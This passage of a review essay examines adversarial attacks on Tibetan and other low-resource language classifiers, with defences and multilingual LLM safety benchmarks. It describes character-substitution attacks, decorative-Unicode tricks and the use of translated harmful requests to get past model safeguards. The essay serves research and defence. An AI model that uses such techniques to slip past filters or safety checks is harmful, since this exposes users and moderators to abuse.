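| Candidates | 50 syllables that fit the context | Include characters that sound alike, with part of the sound in Latin letters |
| Check on meaning during the attack | None | Sentence similarity |
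| Average change | 5–9% of letters | 15–18% of the text |
| Success rate | 95–99.9% | 33–66% |

The Chinese definition of success follows from the published numbers. BERT's accuracy on shopping reviews fell from 93.7% to 34.0%, and

$$\frac{93.7 - 34.0}{93.7} = 63.7\%$$

which is exactly the success rate in the paper. The same sum works for the other datasets.

Using this definition for Tibetan removes much of the contrast, at least for TSAttacker, the weaker Tibetan attack. It overturned 58% of the base CINO's correct answers on sentiment, and CMAttack overturned 60–66% on the two sets of Chinese reviews. These similar rates don't show that the classifiers are equally robust, because the attacks differ. The apparent gap also depends on which Tibetan attack is used for the comparison, with little or no gap for TSAttacker and a very large one for TSTricker.

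The biggest remaining difference is in the candidate replacements. A typical CMAttack edit takes *xitong* ("system"), replaces the second character with another one pronounced *tong*, and adds "ong" after it in Latin letters. This looks strange, but Chinese readers can sound it out. People labelled the altered shopping reviews with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the originals. By contrast, only 1–2% of TSTricker's successful attacks made it into AdvTS.

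A fair comparison would use the same labelled texts in both languages. It would test either one model trained on both languages or two models matched in design, size and training text, and attack only the texts that each classifier labels correctly. The attacker would have the same number of candidates and queries in each language, and could change the same share of the text. Several training runs would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

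Readers of each language would then have to judge the altered texts, because equal rules don't guarantee equal changes in meaning. Suppose an attack overturns 60% of correct answers in both languages, but readers accept 90% of the altered texts in one and 45% in the other. The rates that count are

$$0.60 \times 0.90 = 54\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.60 \times 0.45 = 27\%$$

so the second classifier, which looked just as fragile, gave a clearly wrong answer half as often.

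Lent's experiment meets most of these conditions, but not the last. SIB200 also has a Tibetan version, and fastText has Tibetan vectors, so a researcher could run Lent's attack on CINO in both Tibetan and Chinese and have readers of each language check the results.

### Possible causes of fragility

Cao and colleagues attribute the weakness of minority-language models to a shortage of text. The Goldfish models offer the cleanest test of this idea because the two largest have the same number of parameters but were trained on different amounts of text, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The additional text lowered TextFooler's success on SIB200 by 6 to 9 points, but on Taxi1500 it made no difference or slightly increased it.

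So more text sometimes helps. But the amount of text can't fully explain the gap on SIB200, which was widest, at 50% against 34%, when the models had 1,000 megabytes in every language. Other possible causes include the quality of the text, the grammar of the languages and the quality of the attack's candidates, and Lent's experiment can't separate these.

The same comparison suggests that poor tokenizers aren't the main cause of that gap. Each Goldfish model has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces for its one language, so none has to break up a rare script with a vocabulary meant for a hundred other languages. Tokenization may still be a serious problem for Tibetan in large multilingual models, which Lent didn't test.

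Experiments in English provide some direct evidence that tokenization affects robustness. *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (2020) describes an encoding that separates a word's base form from its ending before the tokenizer splits it. If an attack changes "walks" to "walked", the model still receives the same base form. With this encoding, the tokens for original and altered sentences were 1–2.5% more similar, and the models were more robust to the attack. An equivalent experiment in Tibetan would compare two models that differ only in whether a misspelled syllable is split into fragments.

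Small models did badly in Lent's tests, and Lent concludes that size matters. But the biggest improvement, between the 10 and 100 megabyte Goldfish models, came with ten times the text as well as three times the parameters, so model size alone may not explain it. XLM-R base and large are a better comparison. The large version lost 3 to 7 points less than the base version on SIB200, but 2 to 4 points more on Taxi1500. The results for the different sizes of CINO are just as inconclusive.

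Multilingual models seem to be more robust in some settings. XLM-R usually beat the single-language models in Lent's tests, and in Ukrainian it lost 24 points on average under TextFooler while the Ukrainian model lost 30. But CINO and two other models that cover between 4 and 26 languages did not consistently beat single-language models of similar size. *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (2021) describes a question-answering system that did better on ordinary questions after training in six languages but was more vulnerable to misleading sentences. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a review that Lent co-wrote, cites evidence that multilingual models are also more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct a private text from its vectors and to attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training.

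Low starting accuracy plausibly makes a classifier easier to attack, because a small change to the text can overturn an answer that was barely right. The 5 megabyte Goldfish models fit this explanation. Their accuracy on SIB200 was 35% in the low-resource languages, and attacks overturned 84% of those correct answers. XLM-R large, however, started at 88% in the low-resource group and 89% in the others, so starting accuracy doesn't explain its gap between languages. For the Tibetan classifiers, which start at around 70%, nobody has separated the effect of low accuracy from the effect of the language.

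### Training on adversarial texts

The Tibetan attack experiments described earlier tested no defences, so evidence about defences must come from other languages. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts to the training data and keep the original labels.

In their Chinese experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the defence lowered CMAttack's success against BERT on shopping reviews from 63.7% to 46.5%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.7% to 95.0%. Under attack, BERT would classify about 51% of reviews correctly instead of 34%, a real improvement but still a poor result. RoBERTa gained about as much.

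Alajmi and colleagues report a small cost in Arabic, of 1–2% in ordinary accuracy and 25–40% more training time. The benefit depended heavily on the attack:

| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | Diacritics | 2% | 23% |
| AraBERT | Look-alike letters | 0% | 21% |
| CaMeLBERT | Look-alike letters | 17% | 34% |
| AraBERT | Paraphrase | 14% | 52% |
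| MARBERT | Paraphrase | 14% | 62% |

The defence worked worst against single-letter changes. This is discouraging for Tibetan, because most of the texts that readers accepted for AdvTS came from look-alike syllables.

Generating the training texts also takes many queries. An attack with 50 candidates per syllable needs up to 833 queries for an average title, or about six million for the roughly 7,400 training texts in the Tibetan title dataset. That is manageable on a developer's own machine, but the news documents would need over 260 million queries, on much longer texts. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) describes a faster method for English. The researchers attacked a smaller set of texts, noted which changes of word ending tended to work, and sampled similar changes for the training data. The models became much more robust,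 with about the same accuracy on unaltered text.

Adversarial training might be even more attractive when data is scarce. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) tested it on programs that label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in 27 languages, and found it especially good at preventing overfitting (memorising the training examples) when there were few examples. However, the paper measured accuracy on ordinary text, not resistance to an attacker.

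The labels are a bigger obstacle than the computing. If TSTricker changes "excellent" to "terrible" and the developer keeps the label "positive", the classifier learns from a wrong label. Training on TSTricker's unfiltered output could therefore make a Tibetan classifier less accurate even as its score against TSTricker improved. Look-alike replacements are safer because readers accept more of them. A few hundred annotator-checked texts, like those in AdvTS, are too few for training but enough to test whether it worked.

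### Normalization

Some attacks are much easier to undo. Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026), in *TinyAttack*, rewrote text in the decorative Unicode letters used on social media, such as 𝗯𝗼𝗹𝗱 or 𝓼𝓬𝓻𝓲𝓹𝓽. Performance fell by 29–92% with open models and by 6–88.5% with closed ones, including versions of Gemini and GPT. But a standard Unicode procedure converts many of these characters back to plain letters, so a developer could remove part of the attack with a line of code before the text reaches the model.

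The Arabic diacritics attack should be similarly easy to block. The tweets had no diacritics before the attack, so deleting every diacritic would restore the original text exactly. In other texts, this would lose information where a writer added a mark to tell two words apart. Alajmi and colleagues don't report trying this defence, but it may make the model whose score fell from 94% to 2% quite safe from the attack.

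For Tibetan, normalization would help with stacks that look the same but are encoded differently. It can't stop TSAttacker, TSTricker or TSCheater, because they substitute ordinary syllables that are encoded normally.

### Why a syllable checker isn't enough

Checking each syllable against the spelling rules is the obvious defence for Tibetan and would catch many of DAAttacker's letter insertions and deletions. Alajmi and colleagues list two early letter-level attacks on English text, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, whose inventors tried the same idea, spelling correction, as a defence.

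But such a checker accepts *dad* in place of *dang*, because both are legal syllables, and it accepts any other replacement that an attack takes from a list of real syllables.

A better checker would test whether each syllable is likely in its sentence. A masked language model can estimate this, and *dad* between two nouns should get a very low probability. The checker could then look up the syllable's look-alikes in a database such as TSVSDB, which the attacker also uses, and substitute the one that fits best. This might work well against TSCheater, but it would do much less against TSTricker, which picks its candidates because a masked language model gives them high probabilities.

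Context checks also make mistakes, and these add up. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of good syllables, it will flag something in 15% of normal 16-syllable titles:

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

In a document of 689 syllables, it will almost always flag something. Names and Sanskrit words would probably be affected most because they are rare and hard to predict. In news, they are also often the best clue to the topic.

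### Detecting attacks, and reading bytes or pictures

Developers can also try to detect altered texts and set them aside without correcting them. Alajmi and colleagues describe several methods for English. One flags texts with an unusual number of rare words, because attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Another measures how importance is distributed across the words in a text, which an attack can change. The first should work better against TSCheater, which does not favour common syllables, than against TSTricker. Both methods would need tuning for Tibetan, where religious texts full of rare syllables are normal.

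A more drastic option is to replace the usual tokenizer with a model that reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store it. A Tibetan letter takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so an average title has about 190. Changing one letter affects at most three of them and can't turn the whole syllable into an "unknown" token. The drawback is that inputs become much longer. An average news document would come to roughly 10,000 bytes, far more than the 512 tokens that XLM-R can read at once.

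Other models read an image of the text. These should be immune to invisible characters and duplicate codes, since texts that look identical produce the same image. Look-alike syllables are harder to handle. If the model treats *ston* and *sten* as nearly the same picture, swapping them won't disturb it much, but it may also confuse the two in unaltered text.

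## Surveys of what has been tested, and why minority languages are tested so little

Research on attacking and defending language models is mostly about English. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and found English in 97% of them. The papers cover 22 languages, but 16 of these appear in only one paper each, and four papers account for all 16. One of the four, by Cao and colleagues, is the first study of attacks in Tibetan, and the review counts it as the only work on a "truly low-resource language".

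That count of one depends on the definition of "low-resource". Another of the 80 papers includes Javanese, which Lent, the review's first author, later classed as low-resource in the 70-language experiment. The sample also includes only 70 of roughly 200 security papers from the field's main conferences, but a few more papers would hardly change the proportions.

Safety research on chatbots, which mostly examines whether a model produces harmful answers, has a similar bias. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, and that the gap was growing. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were entirely in English.

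Even researchers who look beyond English tend to choose major languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviews 43 studies whose datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese appears 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. About a fifth of the datasets include at least one language with "minimal resources and weak digital presence", a description that fits Tibetan.

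Sino-Tibetan languages appear in 54% of the datasets counted by Krasnodębska and colleagues, but nearly all of that coverage is Chinese. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples. The researchers left out papers about a single language, so their counts don't measure how often anyone has tested Tibetan by itself.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, searched specifically for work on such languages and kept 50 papers from about 1,500 records. Fifty is a small number for a search that covered safety training, harmful output and attacks in any low-resource language. The share of records kept doesn't measure neglect, because many of the discarded ones were duplicates or off-topic.

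### What exists for Tibetan

The 2025 survey of Tibetan AI by Huang and colleagues describes in some detail where the effort has gone. Raw Tibetan text is less scarce than it used to be. One recent corpus, TIB-STC, has over 11 billion tokens. Another, from the research group TJUNLP, has 72 gigabytes of Tibetan, more than twice as much text as CINO's developers used for all their languages together, although some of the TJUNLP text is machine-translated.

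Labelled data is a different matter. The survey lists nine main annotated datasets, for tasks such as speech recognition, question answering and summarization. None of the nine sorts texts by topic or sentiment, which is the kind of data that all the Tibetan attack studies needed. (TNCC and TU_SA, the datasets those studies used, aren't on the list.)

The survey also states that FLORES-200, a translation test, is the only multilingual benchmark that includes Tibetan. That is wrong, because SIB200 and the reading test Belebele also include it. Researchers who rely on the survey may miss these two benchmarks.

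The survey says little about robustness. A large table matches models to 14 tasks, from word segmentation to image captioning, but resistance to attack is not among them. The survey then discusses five challenges for the field: scarce data, new vocabulary, manual checking, encoding, and ethics and safety. The discussion of ethics and safety covers bias, misinformation, surveillance and harmful output, but not deliberately altered input. Robustness comes up in passing, for instance as a reason to use a certain type of classifier on text with scanning errors.

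The later survey by Cao and colleagues does cover attacks on Tibetan models, but its authors belong to the team that built them.

### Attack tools made for English

A researcher who wants to attack an English classifier can usually download an existing attack. Two popular toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, package published methods so that they run with little extra code. Most of these methods are for English, but both toolkits also have some for Chinese, and TextAttack has a few for French and Spanish.

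Moving an attack to another language is harder than swapping the dictionary. Lent lists what TextFooler needs at each step:

- a list of common function words to leave alone;
- word vectors trained specifically to put synonyms close together, which its inventors had only for English;
- a part-of-speech tagger, so that a noun replaces a noun;
- a sentence encoder, to check that the altered text still means about the same.

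Ready-made taggers existed for only 45 of the 70 languages in the experiment, and most of the 70 had no sentence encoder. Lent used ordinary fastText vectors, lowered the required similarity from 0.7 to 0.6, and dropped the other three components. These changes let the attack run in every language, but with less control over how it changes the meaning.

Attacks that alter letters don't transfer easily between scripts either. Deleting a random letter from an English word looks like a typing error, but deleting a random character from a Chinese sentence can change its meaning. Natural Chinese errors are more often a wrong character with the right sound. In Arabic, removing the first or last letter of a word can leave a combination that the script doesn't allow. Designing attacks for a script therefore requires someone who knows which errors its readers would accept as ordinary mistakes.

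Missing software explains a lot about why languages with no tools are tested so little, but it explains less about Tibetan. Tibetan has fastText vectors, several segmenters and more than one pretrained model, and the first attack study appeared only a year after Tibetan-BERT. Anyone who wanted to test a Tibetan classifier in 2026 could do so, which suggests that missing software is no longer the main obstacle.

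### Small test sets and few readers

An attack experiment also needs labelled texts. Lent points out that the usual English datasets are much larger than the two that cover all 70 languages. Small test sets give imprecise results. The last column below gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50%, which is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ texts.

| Dataset | Language | Texts held out | Margin of error |
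|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | English | 38,000 | ±0.5 points |
| IMDB film reviews | English | 25,000 | ±0.6 |
| AG's News | English | 7,600 | ±1.1 |
| TU_SA | Tibetan | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| TNCC titles | Tibetan | 927 | ±3.2 |
| SIB200 | each of about 200 | 204 | ±6.9 |
| Taxi1500 | each of about 1,500 | 111 | ±9.3 |

With 111 texts, a study can tell a collapse from a scratch, but it can't rank two models that differ by five points. (English attack studies typically use about 1,000 texts, so the Tibetan sets are not unusually small for this purpose.)

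Some of the test sets are translations, which could make a model look better or worse than it is. Lent cites evidence that translated text is simpler than text originally written in the language, and that models therefore score too well on it. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the opposite risk with automatic translation, which introduces grammatical errors and shifts in meaning. People proofread TU_SA, so it is more likely to inflate scores than to lower them.

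Someone also has to read the results. Huang and colleagues list a shortage of qualified annotators among the main difficulties in Tibetan AI, along with the time annotation takes and the different standards experts apply. They recommend letting an AI system check most of the data and sending only doubtful cases to people.

That may work for spotting inconsistent labels, but it is poorly suited to adversarial texts. Those texts exist because a model got them wrong, and another model trained on similar Tibetan text may also get them wrong with full confidence, and so never flag them for a human. No current Tibetan model could safely replace the three annotators who worked on AdvTS.

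The same shortage affects better-resourced languages. Only four of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed relied on human evaluation alone, probably because multilingual annotation is expensive.

### What developers gain

A company with enough money could overcome most of these obstacles. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026; first released in April 2025) examines whether companies have any reason to. Chinese developers have better access than anyone else to text in China's minority languages, so if they made any effort, their models should handle those languages better than Western models do.

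The study compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used 21 language variants and three tests.

The first test measured "information parity" on 997 sentences translated from English:

$$\text{IP} = \frac{\text{NLL}(\text{English text})}{\text{NLL}(\text{translation})}$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a text is to a model. If the translation is much less probable than the English original, the ratio is low and the model handles that language poorly. The second test was Belebele, which has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages. In the third, the models had to name the language of 101 texts from MC², a collection of web text in Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh as written in China.

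The Chinese models were clearly better at Mandarin, but the two groups were otherwise nearly alike. Across languages, their average scores correlated at 0.93 on information parity and 0.99 on reading. Both groups did well in French and German and badly in China's minority languages.

On the Tibetan reading questions, most models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Yet most identified at least 75% of the Tibetan texts as Tibetan, and did about as well on Mongolian. Most couldn't identify Uyghur, and all of them did poorly on Kazakh. Llama 3, an American model, did best on Uyghur, and Baichuan2, a Chinese model, did worst on all four languages.

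The identification results probably reflect script recognition more than knowledge of the languages. Few other languages use the Tibetan or traditional Mongolian script, so a model can identify the language from the script alone. Uyghur and Kazakh are both written in Arabic letters in China, so distinguishing them from each other, or from Persian, requires some knowledge of the languages. The reading scores are a better measure of whether a model can use Tibetan, and they are very low.

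Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers put Mandarin first and otherwise aim at the same international benchmarks as developers elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, reported results on ten English benchmarks and three in Mandarin. Qwen2.5's developers tested it in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but in none of China's minority languages. Government policy doesn't push developers toward minority languages. China's 2023 rules for generative AI call for diverse training data without mentioning minority languages, and a law passed in 2026 requires that Mandarin be more prominent than a minority language when both appear in public.

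The test scores can't show what developers intended. Chinese and Western developers both train on large web collections such as Common Crawl, which supplied 80% of the text for the Chinese model Yi. A developer who never thought about Tibetan would get much the same scores as one who decided against supporting it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that establishing motives would require interviews and documents. They also tested only small open models, the newest from early 2025, so today's best models may read Tibetan much better.

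The motive hardly matters for robustness, though, because a company that doesn't measure how well its model handles ordinary Tibetan isn't going to pay someone to attack it in Tibetan. The gap is at least partly a matter of choice. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 improved substantially on Tibetan benchmarks after TJUNLP's researchers continued its training on their 72 gigabytes of text.

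### One network of authors

That leaves the testing to universities, and for Tibetan almost entirely to one network of authors at Tibet University and Minzu University of China. A small language has few specialists, and they tend to know one another, so this isn't suspicious in itself. But it affects how far the results can be relied on.

The attack studies share their datasets, most of their victim models and their definition of success, and the AdvTS annotators also came from Tibet University. If one of these choices is poor, it affects every result, so agreement between the studies does not rule out a shared error.

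The team released its code, which makes its results easier to check. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* found no usable public code for 36% of the 80 security papers in its sample. Rerunning the Tibetan code would catch mistakes such as a misplaced table row, but it wouldn't test the experiment's design, because the rerun would use the same one.

A replication would be more useful if the group collected its own Tibetan texts, trained its own classifiers and recruited its own readers, perhaps among Tibetans in India or Nepal. If TSTricker still changed over 90% of the labels and readers still rejected nearly all of the altered texts, both findings would be much better supported. The field also depends on a few researchers, and could stop if two or three of them moved on to other work.

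### Should accuracy come first?

There is a reasonable argument that this testing can wait. If a model is only guessing at Tibetan reading questions, an attacker has no correct understanding to disrupt. Even the Tibetan news classifiers get about three titles in ten wrong without an attack. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) finds that most languages lag in capability as well as safety. Speakers of these languages will meet ordinary errors far more often than errors caused by attacks.

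Building adversarial test sets also takes substantial work. Three annotators judged each of the 593 texts in AdvTS, making 1,779 judgements, not counting those on texts they rejected. If labelling a news title takes about as long as judging an altered one, the same effort could have expanded TNCC's roughly 7,400 training titles by nearly a quarter. The extra labels might have made the classifiers more accurate, and perhaps a little harder to fool.

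The usual reply is that companies release systems before they are accurate. Yong and colleagues looked at the published system reports of 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described any safety work in languages other than English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa, a major West African language, where a chatbot recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

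The Hausa case shows that people can get dangerous answers from a model that isn't ready for their language. But the model made an ordinary mistake without being attacked, and the obvious remedy would be to improve its Hausa. The example therefore supports the accuracy-first view about as well as it supports the reply.

A better reason to test robustness early is that accuracy is an average over ordinary texts, while an attacker chooses which texts to send. Suppose a filter catches 75% of ordinary abusive posts. A harasser who learns which misspelling gets past it can get every post through, and the 75% figure doesn't measure this risk. Raising the average to 85% may not help with that misspelling.

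Whether to test accuracy before robustness therefore depends on the system. An attack experiment would waste annotators' time on a chatbot that scores no better than chance in Tibetan. But if a classifier is right 70% or 80% of the time and already filters what people post, it makes sense to run at least a simple robustness test alongside the accuracy test. One option is to add random misspellings to the test set, which requires no search for effective attacks and few human judgements.

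Speakers may also have their own priorities. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* describes a norm among researchers on low-resource languages that a community's needs should guide the work and that researchers should seek its consent. Security researchers, by contrast, generally don't ask permission to probe software on their own machines. The review warns against treating a language as a mere tool for experiments, but it also warns that a long wait for consent could leave the language's speakers exposed to attackers who won't ask for it.

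## Safety tests of large language models in minority languages

An attack on a Tibetan news classifier succeeds if a small edit changes the label. Large language models can also make mistakes on edited text, as the Polish and Ukrainian experiments showed. But researchers who test the safety of these models usually leave the text unedited and test whether a model still behaves safely in a given language. They might check, for example, whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili or Tibetan.

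Mustafa and Wu (2026) explain that models learn many languages during pretraining, but that later safety training covers far fewer. A model may therefore understand a request in a language in which its developers never trained it to refuse.

### Multiple-choice tests in Tibetan

*TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Ti-SafetyBench, the first large safety test in Tibetan. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, including mental health, illegal activities and privacy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the questions from a Chinese benchmark, and Tibetan specialists and annotators corrected the translations.

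Random guessing would score 36.7% overall, ranging from 26% on ethics to 50% on bias, because some questions have more options than others. Gao and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The strict method counts an answer as correct only if the model directly picks one valid option and that option is right. The lenient method is meant to estimate the best score the model could have achieved, by also using responses that discuss several options and checking which options remain.

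Eight of the 13 models scored below 36.7% on the strict method, and seven did on the lenient one. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 50.5% and 58.5% respectively. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are hard to align with safety principles in Tibetan.

The lowest scores probably have little to do with safety, though. A model that understood nothing and guessed would still get about 37%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9.4%. The likeliest explanation is that it usually failed to give a valid answer at all. If it guessed at random whenever it did give one, it must have answered only about a quarter of the questions:

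$$\frac{9.4}{36.7} \approx 0.26$$

DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24.3% to 46.8% when the scoring changed from strict to lenient, with no change in what it had written.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones read Tibetan much better. Gao and colleagues translated the general-knowledge half of the same benchmark from CMMLU, a Chinese test, and the best score on it in early 2025 was 35.6%. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash got 81.9% on Tibetan questions from CMMLU. The two tests may have used different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 points.

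### Fourteen models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur

CMiLBench, by Li and colleagues, is a set of 17 tasks in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. Five of the tasks concern safety: discrimination, rights protection, commercial compliance, service safety and value alignment. Li and colleagues took these five from another Chinese benchmark, machine-translated them, and had language experts correct every line. They gave the models instructions in Standard Chinese and questions in the minority language.

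The table shows each model's average score on the five safety tasks, for eight of the 14 models. The column for general tasks covers skills such as reading comprehension and mathematics. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | General tasks, Tibetan | Safety, Tibetan | Safety, Mongolian | Safety, Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.3 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 37.9 |
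| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 66.4 | 51.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 | 65.1 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 52.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 68.6 |
| Average of all 14 | 44.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 56.5 |

Models that do better on general tasks in Tibetan also tend to have higher safety scores in that language (the correlation across all 14 models is about 0.64), but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, has nearly the same Tibetan safety score as Gemini, although it is far worse at the language. It handles Uyghur better than Tibetan, yet its safety score in Uyghur is about half as high. Mistral 7B is poor at all three languages, but its Uyghur safety score is within about a point of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

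Qwen2.5 and Gemini have nearly the same average because of one task. On service safety in Tibetan, Qwen2.5 scored 84.5% and Gemini 43.3%. On the other four tasks, Gemini averaged 82.5% and Qwen2.5 70.5%. The service safety scores are all multiples of 1/97, so the task apparently has only 97 questions, and its scores have a margin of error of about 10 points. It has the same weight in the average as the larger tasks.

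Li and colleagues think safety scores vary widely because developers align their models differently. Some of the variation may instead come from the format of the answers. The scoring program looks for an exact match and, on multiple-choice tasks, cuts off each response after 100 tokens, so a model that hasn't given its choice by then gets no credit.

Four open models appear in both Tibetan benchmarks, and their scores suggest that the design of the test matters a great deal:

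| Model | Ti-SafetyBench, strict | Ti-SafetyBench, lenient | CMiLBench, Tibetan safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 12.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 | 37.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.9 | 30.6 | 73.3 |

The small Llama does much worse than the large one on Ti-SafetyBench but much better on CMiLBench. The benchmarks use different questions and instructions, so the scores needn't match, but if both measured how safe a model is in Tibetan, they should rank the two Llamas in the same order.

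CMiLBench can't show a gap between minority languages and Chinese because its tables have no column for Chinese. Li and colleagues could easily add one, since the safety questions were originally in Chinese. They find that average scores are higher for languages with more available text, but the benchmark covers only three languages, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Knowing the rules and following them

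A multiple-choice safety test checks whether a model can pick the approved answer from a list. A model that passes may still respond unsafely in actual use.

Multiple-choice safety scores are informative about some risks, such as bad medical advice, because a model that can't pick the safe course of action from a list is unlikely to recommend it unprompted. They are much less informative about how a model responds to a user who wants something harmful. A model could correctly answer that helping someone make a weapon is unacceptable, and then help a user who asks. It could also get the question wrong because its Tibetan is poor, and still refuse the request.

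Safety scores also depend on who decided which answers count as safe. Both Tibetan benchmarks are translated from Chinese ones, so their questions on value alignment reflect Chinese standards for what a chatbot may say. A wrong answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily mean that the model would endanger a Tibetan user.

### Do models refuse less in low-resource languages?

Researchers test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and recording how often it complies. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, found that all four models it tested were much less safe in other languages than in English.

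Some models still comply with harmful requests far more often in some low-resource languages than in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik. But Qwen2.5 14B is another open model from 2024, and newer results are more mixed.

The most thorough of these safety tests comes from a study that used item response theory, a method from school exams. If one pupil gets 80% on an easy paper and another gets 70% on a hard one, the marks alone don't show who is better. Item response theory estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

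*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies this to refusals. The researchers took the 315 requests in MultiJail, a dataset in ten languages, and sent them to 61 configurations of closed models from five families. They collected 1.9 million responses, or about ten for each combination of request, language and configuration. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \theta - \beta - \gamma - \tau$$

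where

- $\theta$ is how safe the model is in general;
- $\beta$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in any language;
- $\gamma$ is how much harder requests are in this language than in English;
- $\tau$ is the additional difficulty of this particular request in this language.

For English, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero. The full version has further terms, including one that allows a particular model to do better or worse in a particular language.

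In an invented example, if $\theta = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the model gives a safe answer in English 88% of the time. In a language with $\gamma = 0.5$, this falls to 82% for a typical request and to 62% for one that is unusually hard in that language ($\tau = 1$). A simple failure rate for the language would combine all of these effects and would depend on how many unusually hard requests the dataset happened to include.

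In the study, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The other 39 are a majority, but 22 exceptions are far too many to treat the older pattern as a rule.

Nobody knows why some models do worse in English. MultiJail's requests might work better in English because people wrote them in that language, but the researchers consider this unlikely because they found the same reversal with XSafety, which was translated differently. The reversal also differs between model families, which may mean that companies balance helpfulness and safety differently.

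The reversal can also occur in open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. But with Olmo, another open model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation.

The language of a request was a poor predictor of whether the answer would be safe. The item-response researchers measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Predicting from each language's average failure rate scored 0.531, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The full model scored 0.940, or 0.888 without $\tau$.

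Much of the difference between languages comes from particular requests. The languages with the least data had the largest share of requests that were harder than in English, with 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be largest for requests about physical matters like theft and weapons, and were smaller for requests about discrimination.

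### The 79-language result

Migone reported in *Global Security Blind Spots* (October 2026) that ten widely used models, when tested in 78 low-resource languages, gave unsafe answers to an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests they had handled safely in English.

Migone's figure is consistent with the finding that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English, because the figure counts only the requests that a model handled safely in English. It can be high even if the model is no safer in English than in any other language.

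Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time at random, whatever the language. Researchers send it 1,000 harmful requests in English and then in another language:

| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 640 | 160 |
| Unsafe in English | 160 | 40 |

The model answered 800 requests safely in English but answered 160 of those unsafely in the other language, so the conditional rate is $160/800 = 20\%$. However, it gave 200 unsafe answers in each language, so there is no overall gap between the languages. The conditional rate leaves out another 160 requests that the model answered unsafely in English but safely in the other language.

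The conditional rate can even fail to show that English is the more dangerous language. If the same model were unsafe 30% of the time in English and 20% in the other language, 700 requests would be safe in English and 140 of those would become unsafe in the other language, so the conditional rate would still be 20%.

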